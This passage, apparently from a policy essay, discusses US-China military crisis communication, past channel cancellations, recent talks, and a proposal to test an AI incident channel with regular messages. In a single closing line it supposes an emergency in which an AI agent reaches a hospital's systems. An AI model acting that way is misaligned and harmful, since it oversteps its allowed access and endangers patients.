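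The history of military contacts between the two countries is more worrying than the chip rules. China cancelled several channels in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has thus withdrawn communication in crises, when an incident channel would be needed most.

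Supporters of a modest channel can point to the talks that the two governments continued this autumn. Their militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They also held their annual talks on safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The September agreement was designed to avoid the dispute over chips, so a new chip rule does not breach it. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, which suggests that it shares some of Washington's concern about where such tools end up.

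Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. McGuire agrees that talks could help both governments understand advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. These hopes are reasonable because neither side would have to slow down. A channel limited to accidents could survive much rivalry, since each country gains from learning that it is not under attack.

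A communication channel between the two governments can exist for years without anyone knowing whether it works. They could test it with little effort by exchanging a test message every week and a real report of a minor incident every few months. If one government stopped answering after a dispute over chips or Taiwan, the other would at least know before an emergency, such as an AI agent reaching a hospital's systems.
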